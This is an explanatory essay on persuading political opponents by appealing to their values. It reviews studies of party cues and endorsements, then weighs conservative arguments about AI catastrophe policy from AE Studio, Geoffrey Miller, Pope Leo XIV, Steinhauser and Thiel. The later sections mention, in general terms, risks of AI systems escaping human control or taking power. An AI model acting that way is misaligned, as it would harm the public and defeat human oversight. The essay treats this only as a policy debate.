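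| Prison reform | Prisons cost a great deal | Texas can treat people on probation and parole instead of paying for 17,000 new beds |
| Health coverage | Uninsured people mean more disease | A state that has banned abortion should insure new mothers for a year |

The arguments in the last column give listeners a reason they can check for why the policy serves the value. The patriotic article gives conservatives a warmer picture of gay couples but little reason to think that marriage, in particular, serves the nation. Jansson and Strimling's message about stable relationships is an exception, since it is close to Sullivan's case. Most campaigners for universal health care would be ashamed to use a purity argument that dwells on infected, unclean people.

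Participants in these experiments also read a message only once, usually from a stranger, and nobody answers it. Sullivan's argument circulated for decades, and Gallagher and others published replies. Repetition could make a real argument more persuasive than an experiment suggests, and replies could make it less persuasive. Voelkel, Mernyk and Willer note that their experiments left out opponents' counterarguments.

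Survey experiments measure what ordinary people think of a policy, but the Texas prison plan and the Mississippi Medicaid bill needed the votes of a few dozen legislators. A legislator may already favor a bill and want a reason he can give his voters. An argument from conservative values could be useful to him even if it moves the average conservative by only one point, and none of these experiments would measure that.

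Realistic messages may be more persuasive. Sarkar and Coppock rated how closely each religious message resembled what people would hear from clergy, and the more realistic messages were 3.4 points more effective than the others. But they made these ratings after seeing the results, and they have little confidence in them.

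## Who makes the argument and what party leaders say against it

In most of these experiments, participants read a message with no named source. In politics, listeners usually know who is speaking or try to guess, which suggests a rival explanation for why reworded messages work. Patriotic wording may persuade conservatives because it makes the speaker sound like one of them, not because it fits their convictions.

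If the argument persuades because it fits a conservative listener's convictions, a known liberal can use it too. If the wording only makes the speaker seem conservative, it stops helping once the audience learns she is liberal, and an anonymous leaflet would work better than a signed one because readers would mistake its author for a conservative.

### Evidence on perceived membership

The main evidence for the rival account is a result that Feinberg and Willer cite from a 2016 study by Wolsko and colleagues. The study's environmental appeals worked partly because conservatives thought the source was one of them. Its main finding later failed to replicate.

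This is a mediation finding, which means researchers measured a possible explanation for an effect, here the reader's impression of the source, and checked whether the effect shrank when they held that impression constant. But, as in the 2015 experiments, a conservative who liked the message for some other reason might have decided afterward that a fellow conservative had written it.

In the experiments with Scott Miller, the invented candidate, conservatives warmed to him even though they knew he was a Democrat, which suggests that listeners don't have to mistake the speaker's party. Voelkel and colleagues also asked participants how similar Miller's values were to their own. Conservatives rated them 18 points more similar after reading the conservative version than when they had read nothing about his principles. This perceived similarity statistically accounted for much of the pattern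 in his support, though that too is only a correlation.

It also does not rule out part of the rival account. A conservative can know that Miller is a Democrat and still think of him as the kind of man he would want for a neighbor, which is a nonpartisan form of group membership.

Conservatives who read nothing about Miller's principles thought his values were as different from their own as conservatives who read the liberal version did. Conservatives therefore assume that a Democrat who avoids talking about values holds liberal ones.

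A better test would vary the wording and the speaker separately. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions*, a 2025 study of views on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, comes close. It was a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a description at random to see which of them matter, and it found that the messenger's party mattered more than the framing. Republicans trusted a Republican messenger about 1.0 point more than a Democratic one on a scale from 0 to 10, but their support for the technology rose by only 0.37, from 3.48 to 3.85. That is about 4 points on a 100-point scale, the same as the best messages in the climate megastudy.

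### What a party's position does to its supporters

A party cue is a signal of where a party or its leaders stand. *Party Over Policy* (Cohen, 2003) describes the classic experiments on party cues. Cohen gave college students with strong political views a made-up newspaper report about either a generous or a harsh welfare plan. The generous plan paid a family with one child almost $800 a month, with food stamps and full medical insurance, for up to eight years. The harsh one paid $250 a month and stopped after a year and a half. Some versions of the report also included which party's members of Congress supported the plan.

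The table gives average support from 1 to 7 in two of his studies, one with 54 liberals and one with 31 conservatives.

| Students | Plan | No party mentioned | Party positions mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | Generous | 4.75 | 3.20 (Republicans in favor) |
| Liberals | Harsh | 3.31 | 5.00 (Democrats in favor) |
| Conservatives | Generous | 3.00 | 5.00 (Republicans in favor) |
| Conservatives | Harsh | 4.71 | 3.57 (Democrats in favor) |

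The students judged the plans in line with their politics when they had no cue, but reversed their preferences when they had one. They denied that their party had influenced them and said that the details of the plan and their own philosophy of government mattered most. People in a similar group readily told Cohen that party leaders swayed others, political opponents more than allies.

The reports usually quoted politicians as well. In one version, a Republican praised the plan for covering people "without undermining a basic work ethic", which is itself moral reframing. To separate the party cue from the reasons, Cohen told 29 liberals about the generous plan and gave half of them only the percentages showing that Democrats opposed it. Support was 5.20 without the cue and 4.07 with it, so the cue lowered support without any argument.

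His last study matters most for reframing. Half of the 49 liberal students in it read that Democrats opposed a job training program that liberals normally liked. Cohen then asked the students to write an editorial that they believed would go to a policy institute. Among those who had not read about the Democrats' opposition, 76 percent wrote in favor of the program, while 71 percent of those who had read about it wrote against. The students who had read about the opposition also more often described the program as stingy, for instance as a source of menial jobs, and they stressed direct help for the poor over personal responsibility.

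The cue had changed both the value that the students thought was at stake and what they believed the program would do. Suppose an advocate has persuaded conservatives that a clinic looks after their own. Once a party leader attacks the clinic, they may see it as a reward for bad behavior, even if the leader doesn't answer the advocate's argument.

The samples were small, and all the participants were students reading about an invented policy. Cohen expected cues to matter less on issues such as abortion, whose moral meaning people have already settled. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking* later found that people resist their leader on issues they care about when the leader moves against their ideology. In a study described in NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), clear information about a policy made people less likely to follow their party, while urging them to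 think harder made no measurable difference. Cohen's students also had clear information and followed their party anyway, so such information may help, but not always.

### Leaders' endorsements of vaccines

In a preregistered experiment in 2021, Pink and colleagues tested how endorsements by real party leaders affected Republicans' intentions to get a COVID-19 vaccine. Some participants saw endorsements by prominent Republicans, including a video of Trump, others saw endorsements by Democrats, including a video of Biden, and a control group saw none. Of the 1,480 participants, those who were unvaccinated reported intentions to get the vaccine that were 5.7 percent higher after the Republican endorsement than in the control group, and 7.0 percent higher than after the Democratic one. In Northwestern University's *Want to vaccinate more Americans* (2021), James Druckman, one of the researchers,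 says respondents reported following the Republican cues "because they would do what they were told."

*Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* (Robertson, Bentele and colleagues, 2021) compared a video of Trump endorsing the vaccine with one of an expert listing facts, among 387 unvaccinated Trump voters. Those who saw the Trump video were 85 percent more likely than the control group to answer "yes" rather than "no" when asked about getting vaccinated. This figure is relative, and it is imprecise because each group had roughly 130 people.

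An endorsement can also drive people away. *Endorsements vs. information* reports experiments run with health authorities during the pandemic. Trump's endorsement in October 2020 lowered vaccination intentions by 9 points and polarized responses. Adding an endorsement by Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, canceled both effects. These experiments addressed the whole public a few weeks before an election, while Pink and colleagues tested Republicans. Expert guidance and nonpartisan information often raised intentions and rarely divided the parties.

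Endorsements from Republican leaders did not close the gap in COVID-19 vaccination between the parties. Several had endorsed the vaccine by the summer of 2021, but others had spent months playing down the virus. *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* cites an estimate that Republicans made up 60 percent of adults still unvaccinated that October.

### When the leader contradicts the message

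Cohen's results suggest that people stop considering arguments once they know their party's position. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested this on a much larger scale, with 24 current policy issues and 48 messages containing arguments and evidence. They randomly assigned partisans to see a message, the contrary position of their own leader (Trump or Biden), both or neither. The leader's position often moved people more than the message did. But the message had about the same effect whether or not people had seen their leader's position.

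Suppose 40 percent of Republicans support a policy, a message raises support by 4 points, and a statement from Trump lowers it by 6.

| What Republicans see | Support |
|---|---|
| Neither | 40% |
| The message | 44% |
| Trump's statement | 34% |
| Both | 38% |

The message raises support by 4 points in either case. If Trump's statement had made Republicans ignore it, support in the last row would have stayed at 34 percent. But support still ends up lower than it started, so an "undiminished" effect doesn't mean that the message makes up for what the statement took away.

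Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reanalyzed the data and found that the results held. The results were also consistent across issues and demographic groups. Tappin (2021), in *Exposure to Arguments and Evidence Changes Partisan Attitudes*, an earlier version of the research, reports the same result whether people saw one leader's position or both. *Updating amidst Disagreement* finds that partisans who know their own party's view still take the other party's position into account. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand's study is better evidence than Cohen's about issues people already know, because it was larger and used real policies. Cohen's may still be the better guide to unfamiliar proposals, because a party can more easily define what they mean.

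### Months of repeated cues

Tappin, Berinsky and Rand point out that their survey gave party leaders' positions without the justifications and talking points that partisan media usually add. In politics, a Republican who hears that Trump opposes a bill will also hear why, often several times a week and from people he likes. His friends may hold the same view and could think less of him for agreeing with the other side, a risk that survey participants don't face.

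The survey also ensured that everyone assigned a message saw it, which a campaign can't do. If a party's supporters see their leader's statement 50 times and the reply once, or never, the reply may be as persuasive as the experiment suggests and still have almost no effect on the party as a whole.

There is also reason to be more optimistic. Because the 24 issues were current, many participants had presumably heard their leader's view before the survey began, so their starting opinions already reflected it. The messages moved them anyway. This suggests that months of cues do not stop people from responding to arguments, though it can't show how long a small gain lasts once they go back to their usual news. Tappin and Hewitt, in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, note that researchers also know little about how long the effects of cues last, although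 perhaps hundreds of experiments have shown that cues change opinions.

### When both sides have a strong argument

Opponents can give reasons as well as cues. The political scientists Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault studied this in work published in 2004, asking people whether an extremist group should be free to hold a rally. People who heard only an appeal to free speech leaned toward allowing it, and people who heard only an appeal to public safety leaned against it. Those who heard both tended to go with the value they already ranked higher.

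Dennis Chong and James Druckman extended this in 2007 by having people rate the strength of the arguments beforehand. Two strong arguments roughly canceled out. A strong argument beat a weak one even when the weak one was repeated, and the weak one could push people toward the opposing side.

So an advocate whose reworded message gained 4 points in a test where people heard only her side shouldn't expect to keep that gain once her opponents reply. The argument may still be worth making, because support might fall if the opponents' message went unanswered.

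These experiments mostly set one value against another, such as free speech against safety. In the harder cases of moral reframing, both sides appeal to the same value. Sullivan and Gallagher both wanted stable families, and both sides of the PEPFAR dispute said they were defending life. Ranking values can't settle such a dispute, so a listener has to decide which linking claim he believes, and he is likely to trust the side he already belongs to. An outside advocate therefore gains more from evidence for the linking claim and a speaker from inside the group than from further work on the wording.

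### Choosing who should speak

Suppose the advocate for the drug treatment clinic, a Democrat from the city, can make the argument herself or ask a county sheriff, a doctor or a Republican state senator to make it.

- **The sheriff** is probably the best choice if residents trust him and he supports the clinic. People expect a sheriff to want arrests. In Cohen's first study, readers liked a plan more when it went against what they expected of the party supporting it, although the difference was only marginally significant for Democrats.
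- **The doctor** suits a meeting with both parties in the room, since expert information moved people in the vaccine experiments without dividing them much.
- **The senator** can do the most among Republicans and may lose some Democrats. He is most useful if the vote depends on Republicans.
- **The advocate** can still make the case. Miller did well as an open Democrat, but nobody knew him, and the residents may know her.

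These are judgments, since no experiment has compared these four speakers. The history of prison reform supports using the sheriff and the senator, because conservatives began to listen when people with conservative credentials vouched for reform.

### When a borrowed value sounds false

Miller could praise tradition without sounding false because he had no record. Listeners will compare a real politician's new language with his record. A city council member who has never mentioned veterans will sound false if he brings them up in the week he needs their votes. A politician also invites suspicion if he uses the value to accuse his listeners, as the mercury campaign did when it addressed legislators who "claim" to be pro-life.

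Dislike of the speaker can have the same effect even when the argument is good. Feinberg and Willer doubt that liberals would accept the argument that the military helps poor and minority Americans if it came from Donald Trump or Sean Hannity, the conservative television host. They expect people to look for reasons to reject it before reading it. This prediction comes from other research on partisanship, and nobody seems to have tested it on a reframed message.

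Criticism of a leader can work when it appeals to his supporters' values. Feinberg and Willer describe a 2018 experiment in which conservatives read that Trump was unfit to be president. They supported him less when the reason given was that he had been disloyal to the country by dodging the draft than when it was that he discriminated against minorities. An opponent who believes that draft dodging is disloyal could honestly make the argument about the draft, but one who dodged it himself should leave the argument to somebody else.

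### Leaders first or voters first

If the party's leaders have said nothing, the advocate should show them the argument privately before she campaigns publicly. Even if she doesn't win their support, she may persuade them to stay quiet or learn that they plan to oppose the clinic. A leader who first hears of the idea from the other party has an easy reason to attack it, and Cohen's last study shows how an attack can change what supporters think the policy is. She should not wait long for an endorsement, though, because opponents can approach the same leaders.

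If the leaders are already opposed, she has less reason to wait. The results of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand suggest that her message will still gain about as much support as it would have without their opposition. In *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*, Rand also concludes that party cues should not deter people from trying to persuade the other side, even if they change minds "only a little bit at a time". She should look for a few respected Republicans who disagree with their leaders, describe the policy clearly, and judge the campaign by how much support it would have lost without her.

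The decision also depends on who votes. Thousands of residents vote in a county referendum, so a shift of a few percentage points may decide it. A bill needs a committee chair to schedule it and enough legislators who can defend their votes at home. In Texas, the Republican speaker's instruction to avoid building prisons came before the reforms, and no shift in public opinion would have been a substitute for it. An advocate for a bill should spend her first month on the chair and use her survey results to show him that his voters won't punish him.

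## Conservative values that warnings of AI catastrophe could invoke

After Republicans won the 2024 elections, AE Studio, a technology company that also does AI safety research, urged people who worry about advanced AI to start talking to conservatives. In *Making a conservative case for alignment*, it reported that more than 98 percent of the alignment researchers and effective altruists it had surveyed did not call themselves conservative. (Alignment means making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Effective altruism is a charitable movement, many of whose members worry about AI.) AE Studio reasoned that conservatives want to preserve what their civilization has built, which an AI beyond human control could destroy. It said this view did not require slowing AI down. It wanted the government to fund alignment research on the scale of the Manhattan Project, because the research might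 make AI more useful as well as safer.

This was an early attempt, and the evidence for it was thin. AE Studio wrote that Republican staffers often became alarmed once someone explained how little engineers understand about the inner workings of these systems, but that is the impression of the people making the pitch. The company also admitted in a footnote that it was asking for money for the kind of research it does. Its advice to have more "genuine conservatives (not just people who are kinda pretending to be)" talk to lawmakers was sounder.

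Ten months later a genuine conservative, the psychology professor Geoffrey Miller, asked for much more. He spoke at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington, whose roughly 1,200 attendees included many Trump administration staffers, and called for an immediate worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than all human beings. *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (Miller, 2025) gives the full text. AE Studio and Miller both wanted to preserve American civilization, but they disagreed about whether engineers can make such an AI safe while companies keep building, and no appeal to values could settle that.

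An AI catastrophe is very large-scale harm from advanced AI. It could come from people misusing AI (for example, to make a biological weapon), from a company or government using it to seize power, or from AI systems that people can no longer control. At worst, it could cause human extinction. Conservatives also worry about harms that have already begun, such as chatbots exposing children to sexual content. A value that supports action on those harms may not support action on catastrophe.

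### Human dignity and the sacred

The religious argument has a simple form.

1. God gave every person a dignity that no machine can share.
2. Companies are building AI that could replace people or rule over them.
3. People should therefore keep AI under human authority and refuse to build what they can't control.

Pope Leo XIV made the fullest religious case for caution about AI in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter on church teaching) published on May 25, 2026. He is not a conservative in the American party sense, and much of the letter is about inequality, but his authority matters to many conservative Catholics. *Pope Leo calls for vigilant approach to artificial intelligence* (Cakirtekin, 2026) quotes him as writing that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed". According to *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* (RNS, 2026), he wants stricter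 national and international regulation and wants to "disarm" AI by freeing it from military and economic competition. He also defended slower adoption, at times, as responsible care for the human family, according to *'Magnifica Humanitas'* (OSV News).

Southern Baptists hold the same value but have mostly applied it to other issues. *America 250, Immigration, Assisted Suicide, Disabilities Addressed in SBC Resolutions* (Baptist Courier, 2026) reports that their national meeting in June affirmed the image of God in people with disabilities and reaffirmed the sanctity of life against assisted suicide. *Resolutions Committee releases slate for 2026 SBC Annual Meeting* (Baptist Press) had named artificial intelligence among the topics, but the closest resolution on the list was about why Christians should still gather in person. Southern Baptist leaders also released a statement on AI that month,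 which *Lifeway, SBC Leaders Respond to Research Findings* (Waggoner, 2026) describes as guidance for pastors on using it. *Pastoral support, AI concerns among 4 resolutions* (The Alabama Baptist, 2026) reports that the state convention in Alabama adopted a resolution on AI in November. *'No machine bears the image of God'* (Yaffee, 2026) reports that the convention's State Board of Missions reminded believers that AI is a tool that does not supersede faith. A person can share all these concerns without fearing that AI will escape human control.

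In an open letter to President Trump in May 2025, the evangelicals Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez supported powerful AI tools that cure diseases but opposed autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control.

This audience already holds the value, but the claim linking it to AI catastrophe faces an objection from the audience's own theology. *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican document of January 2025, teaches that AI can perform tasks but cannot think, and The Boston Pilot's *Old and new* lists among its main points that AI is merely a tool. A believer might reasonably conclude that tools don't rebel, and that people who warn of an AI takeover are attributing a will to a machine. An advocate doesn't have to dispute the doctrine, because something without a will can still escape human control, as a virus can escape from a laboratory.

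Miller appealed to the sacred differently, telling his audience that developers hope to summon a "sand-god", so called because silicon chips come from sand, and that it would demand worship and save nobody. Idolatry is a grave charge among Christians and Jews, but American law doesn't forbid idols and few conservatives would want it to, so the charge supports a sermon or a boycott better than a ban. It also rests on a guess about the motives of many engineers. Miller said the worshippers included "Rationalists", a community to which many AI safety researchers belong. Kaj Sotala, commenting on the talk, objected that anyone it persuaded would discount the people who had worked hardest on the danger. Miller replied that moral stigma is the main social power that opponents of superintelligence have, and that technical safety work often just makes companies look responsible.

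An advocate could also appeal to the sanctity of life, since extinction would kill everyone, born and unborn. Opponents of the mercury campaign argued that polluters don't intend to kill, and defenders of AI companies can say the same. That defense is weaker for AI, because conservatives also condemn people who gamble with other people's lives, and Miller compares building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Some Christians will object that God decides when human history ends. Someone from their own church could best answer that trusting God doesn't excuse recklessness.

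People who want faster AI can also appeal to human dignity. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has predicted that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. If he is right, a long delay would lead to the deaths of sick people whom the new medicines would have saved. Leo also accepts that technology can relieve suffering. So dignity gives people a reason to insist on human control and to reject reckless speed, but it doesn't determine how long a delay is justified.

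### Family and parental authority

Miller devoted most of his talk to education, work and marriage, and his reasons come down to one argument about families.

1. Parents should raise their children, and husbands and wives should depend on each other, without a company or the state taking their place.
2. AI tutors, AI companions and AI workers would take their place.
3. The law should therefore keep AI out of these roles.

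He predicted that AI tutors would give the companies ideological control over the next generation, and doubted that the tutors would teach "national conservatism, family values, and the Christian faith". He expected that young people who got used to an AI boyfriend or girlfriend would find no human good enough to marry. He said that once AI did every job, families would live on government payments, which he thought would cost $20 trillion a year, or about $59,000 for every American.

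He chose these subjects for a tactical reason. He told the audience that many people seem "weirdly unconcerned" about extinction because they find it speculative or distant, so he would describe what happens if everyone survives.

Conservatives hold this value, and the claim that AI threatens it is strongest for harms that people can already see. Miller said his students use AI to cheat and that he now gives only pencil-and-paper tests. Pope Leo called for rules to protect the young from grooming and from violent or degrading AI-generated content, according to Engadget's *Pope Leo calls for AI to serve humanity and not concentrate power*. Miller's prediction about marriage is a guess about how people will behave around machines that don't exist yet.

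These concerns justify age limits, parental consent and restrictions on AI companions, but they have little to do with catastrophe. If Congress banned AI companions for anyone under 18, a company could comply by checking ages and still train its next model as planned. An advocate who backed the law because she fears extinction would have helped children, which is worth doing, but would not have reduced the risk that worries her.

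The argument about jobs comes closer to a case against building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do any job as well as a capable person. Permanent unemployment for everyone would require such AI, so a conservative who wants to preserve the breadwinner has a reason to oppose building it. But he could also settle for keeping it out of offices and factories while the army builds it, or for Leo's answer of retraining and employment protection.

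Advocates sometimes connect the two kinds of harm by arguing that a company that can't keep its chatbot from harming a teenager shouldn't be trusted with superintelligence. This is a fair criticism of how careful the company is, but the listener still needs evidence that superintelligence would be dangerous.

Opponents of regulation can appeal to parental authority too. A homeschooling mother may want an AI tutor trained on her church's doctrine, and she may resent a federal official who forbids it. Miller would presumably reply that the companies, not the mother, would choose what it teaches. Whether he is right depends on how many companies make good models and how far parents can change them. His argument is not against all AI. He advises a company that uses AI to help people find a spouse, and he distinguishes such single-purpose systems from superintelligence.

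### National loyalty and security

Brendan Steinhauser runs the Alliance for Secure AI, which informs policymakers and the public about advanced AI. In Townhall's *Why Conservatives Must Lead on Securing AI*, he listed ways America's enemies might use it, including building a biological weapon that kills hundreds of millions of people and launching cyberattacks on power, water and communications.

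1. The government must protect the nation from its enemies.
2. Advanced AI would give those enemies new means of attack.
3. The government should therefore secure AI now.

Almost all conservatives accept the value, and the linking claim doesn't require believing that machines have goals of their own. It supports guarding laboratories against spies and testing whether a new model can help someone make a weapon. Steinhauser asked only for "proper safeguards".

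His enemies are all human, so to extend the argument to loss of control, an advocate has to present the AI itself as a threat to the nation. AE Studio did so by arguing that an AGI beyond American control would threaten American sovereignty as much as a Chinese AGI would. Miller called superintelligences invaders who would take American jobs, multiply by the billion and never assimilate, and he told an audience that wants strong borders to defend its "digital borders" as well. Miller opposes mass immigration, but an advocate who welcomes immigrants couldn't use this comparison honestly, and she would be reinforcing an attitude she rejects. The comparison also misleads in one respect, because American companies are building these systems at home, so border controls couldn't keep them out.

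The strongest conservative argument for building AI quickly starts from the same value. If China builds superintelligence first, it could dominate the United States, so America must not slow down. Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that his administration would keep the country in the lead in AI. Miller replied that the two countries are "racing off a cliff", and that neither would want to cheat on a global ban once both understood this.

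A calculation shows what they disagree about. Suppose that, for the United States, beating China is worth 10 points, losing to China is worth −10, and losing control of superintelligence is worth −100, whichever country built it. If both countries race, each is equally likely to win. The table gives the average result for the United States if the builder has a 2 percent or a 20 percent chance of losing control.

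| What the countries do | 2 percent chance | 20 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 |
| The US races, China stops | 7.8 | −12 |
| The US stops, China races | −11.8 | −28 |
| Both race | −2 | −20 |

At a 2 percent risk, the United States does better by racing whatever China does. At 20 percent, it should stop if China stops, because winning is no longer worth the danger. So Miller is right that the temptation to cheat disappears when the risk is high. But the United States should still race if it expects China to, since its payoff is −20 if it races and −28 if it stops. Each country therefore needs to be able to check that the other has stopped, and Miller was too optimistic when he said they could "easily" agree.

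With these numbers, racing China is tempting only if the risk of doom is below about 9 percent. Miller claims that most AI safety experts put the risk at 20 percent or more, but many other researchers put it much lower. The threshold would rise to 50 percent if beating China were worth 100 points instead of 10. So two patriots can share the same value and still disagree about the race because one thinks AI is easier to control or fears Chinese power more.

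Even in the 2 percent column, both countries do better if both stop than if both race, so someone who thinks the danger is small could still support an agreement that inspectors can enforce. Ronald Reagan, whose fight against Soviet communism Steinhauser invoked, gives conservatives a precedent. After a large military buildup, he signed a treaty in 1987 that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles and allowed inspections on each side's territory. But AI development may be harder to verify than missiles, and China's interest in an agreement is uncertain. AE Studio noted that Xi Jinping has said AI must remain controllable, but advised readers to be somewhat skeptical of such statements.

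### Liberty and distrust of concentrated power

Steinhauser also asked whether conservatives trust the largest technology companies to develop AI without oversight. He reminded them of censorship on social media, of what he called the companies' collusion with the Biden administration, and of the National Security Agency surveillance revealed in 2013. He feared that companies and government would use AGI together to track citizens and silence dissent.

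1. Nobody should hold power that others cannot check.
2. Advanced AI would give a few companies or officials that kind of power.
3. The law should therefore limit what they can do with it.

Leo made a similar point when he wrote that AI tends to amplify the power of people who already have money, expertise and data. This is plausible, since few organizations can afford to train the most advanced systems. The value supports public disclosure of what companies are building, limits on government surveillance, and protection for employees who report dangers. It applies directly to catastrophe through a seizure of power, but it applies to loss of control only if the listener can imagine the AI itself as a ruler nobody can check.

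Steinhauser also argued that the companies have "left-wing leanings". If party loyalty moves his readers, that argument will weaken whenever technology executives befriend a Republican president. Sam Altman of OpenAI had already joined Trump in January 2025 to announce Stargate, a $500 billion data center project. An advocate who objects to anyone holding such power won't have to change her argument after each election.

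Conservatives who oppose AI regulation start from the same distrust but direct it at regulators. A large company can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small competitor, and it may help write them. Economists call this regulatory capture. Vance said in Paris that when large companies ask for safety rules, officials should ask whether those rules would benefit the public or the companies. He also warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off.

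Defenders of free enterprise think that people should be free to build and sell things unless someone can show harm, that competition exposes mistakes faster than officials do, and that growth pays for everything else, including national defense. Steinhauser acknowledged part of this, calling business expansion, job creation and growth hallmarks of the conservative cause. The argument works well for ordinary products, because customers can stop buying a bad one and its maker can fix it, but it works badly for a product whose first serious failure might harm everyone, including people who never bought it.

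A license gives an official the power to decide who may build AI, while a rule that companies must publish their test results gives him much less power. An advocate who appeals to liberty should therefore prefer the publication rule where it is enough, though it probably would not stop a company determined to build superintelligence.

### Peter Thiel's warning about the warners

Thiel, who co-founded the data analysis company Palantir and was the first outside investor in Facebook, has turned the fear of concentrated power into a religious argument against people who warn of AI catastrophe. He lectured on it in San Francisco in 2025 and in Rome in 2026, and published two essays with Sam Wolfe in *First Things*, a conservative religious journal. The clearest account in his own words is an October 2024 interview with the Hoover Institution. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a false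 savior who rules before the end of the world. Thiel says the Antichrist could be a person, a type or a system, and associates him with a single world state.

1. Since 1945 people have had weapons that could end the world, and AI may add to them.
2. Frightened people will accept a power that promises them "peace and safety", which Paul associates with sudden destruction in his first letter to the Thessalonians.
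3. To stop dangerous AI everywhere, a government would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere".
4. Only a world state could do that, and nobody outside it could check it.
5. A society that gives up technology will also stop growing. Its citizens will fight over a fixed amount of wealth, and it will become more totalitarian.
6. The greater danger is therefore the world state that people build to escape catastrophe.

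Thiel doesn't deny that technology is dangerous. He told the interviewer that people should worry about both Armageddon and the Antichrist, but more about the Antichrist because nobody else does. He also thought a world state might fail and the AI could still go mad. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* that Thiel casts AI safety researchers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky as unwitting "legionnaires" of the Antichrist because, though they mean well, they help create the treaties and AI moratoriums that a future tyrant would use.

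The second essay, from July 2026, is mainly about Pope Benedict XVI. Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026) reproduces long passages in which Thiel claims that Benedict believed he was living in the last days and that he suspected a liberal theologian who sought world peace through a shared global ethic. According to RELEVANT's *Peter Thiel Has Spent Three Years Lecturing on the Antichrist*, Thiel also attacked the current pope, Leo, in leaked recordings, calling him Beijing's "useful idiot" for supporting AI regulation.

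Farrow writes in *Corrupting the Katechon* that the first essay was the journal's second most popular article of 2025. The National Catholic Reporter notes that Vance once worked at an investment firm Thiel co-founded and credits Thiel with a major part in his journey to Catholicism, but this doesn't show that Vance accepts the argument.

David Gibson of Fordham University, whose analysis RELEVANT summarizes, thinks Thiel's theory is a fairly standard evangelical view of the end times and that Thiel misreads Benedict, who was writing about the future of the church. Lichtenberg objects that the theory condemns exactly the people who would regulate Thiel's investments, and that it ends the debate because nobody can negotiate with the Antichrist's helpers. Thiel's financial interest is a reason to check his argument carefully but doesn't refute it. *A tech-fueled Antichrist would be bad. Obsessing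 over the Antichrist is worse*, published by the conservative outlet Blaze Media, asks why the Antichrist would halt technology when new inventions would make him look more godlike.

Thiel's premises are also a problem for anyone who uses them to defend an American race for superintelligence. He regards the United States as the katechon, the force that restrains the Antichrist. But The UnPopulist's *Peter Thiel Looks Everywhere for the Antichrist Except the Mirror* quotes him as conceding that America is also the natural candidate for the Antichrist, since only a very powerful country could be either. If one government or company won the race and controlled an AI stronger than every rival, it would have the unchecked power that Thiel fears a treaty would create.

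An advocate should take the third step of Thiel's argument most seriously, because it is a factual claim. Training the most advanced AI now takes huge data centers run by a few companies. Governments could inspect those without reading anyone's keystrokes, much as they inspect nuclear plants without searching every house. If computing becomes so cheap that someone can build a dangerous system at home, Thiel's claim will become much more plausible, and an agreement that is tolerable now could become oppressive. An advocate can therefore propose a treaty between sovereign nations that covers only the largest projects and expires unless their legislatures renew it. Thiel doesn't reject all treaties. He said a country should send trade negotiators who don't believe in the deal, so that they will hold out for good terms.

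### Prudence and inherited institutions

Prudence is the conservative value that fits the fear of extinction most closely, because it warns against changes that nobody can undo.

1. People should change inherited institutions gradually and keep the means to correct mistakes.
2. Advanced AI would change them very fast, and perhaps permanently.
3. Lawmakers should therefore slow it down, or at least keep the power to do so.

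Owen Yingling, a student at the University of Chicago, made this case in *Compact* after the House of Representatives voted in May 2025 to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate later removed the provision. Yingling recalled the buttons that *National Review* sold during the Cold War with the motto "Don't immanentize the eschaton!" The motto, taken from the philosopher Eric Voegelin, means that people shouldn't try to create heaven on earth through politics. Yingling thought Republicans were now helping technologists do that. He quoted the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who said people should embrace their succession by AI, and Altman, who promised a "magic intelligence in the sky". Against them, he cited Russell Kirk's warning about the "cult of Progress" and Michael Oakeshott's preference for "present laughter" over "utopian bliss".

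His policies were modest. He wanted the ban on state laws to expire after two years, so that Congress would have to look at AI again. Anyone who expects AI to improve quickly has reason to revisit the rules often, even without fearing catastrophe. He also pointed to narrow laws that Republicans had supported, which protected workers from genetic discrimination, limited the data that websites collect from children, and let the government block foreign investment in critical technologies.

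The value could justify more than Yingling asked for. Countries usually learn from their mistakes, but no one would be left to learn from extinction, so a prudent person should demand more evidence of safety than he would for a new medicine. The linking claim is harder to establish, because prudent people also distrust predictions. And many conservatives no longer hold the value very firmly. A voter who supported Trump to upend Washington may not be moved by an appeal to go slowly.

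Opponents can also argue that the remedy is imprudent. A permanent worldwide ban on a technology would be a vast political project with consequences that nobody can foresee, and Oakeshott would have distrusted it too. Voegelin's motto applies almost as well to people who claim to know that the world is about to end as to people who promise heaven. Miller's proposal to treat AI developers as "traitors to our nation" and "apostates to our faith" is hard to call prudent. Yingling's proposals are less open to this objection because lawmakers could repeal any of them.

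### Law and accountability

Conservatives who want courts to hold criminals responsible can ask the same of companies.

1. People who endanger others should answer for it under the law.
2. AI companies are exposing the public to serious risks and would not have to bear the full cost.
3. The law should therefore make them answerable.

Steinhauser's refusal to give AI companies "a blank check" is a version of this argument, and Yingling's list of earlier laws shows that Republicans have accepted it for other technologies. Leo asked for clear responsibility at every stage of AI development and for independent oversight. An advocate using this value needs to say who is responsible, because if a criminal uses a model to write a virus, the developer, the business that sold access and the criminal may each blame the others.

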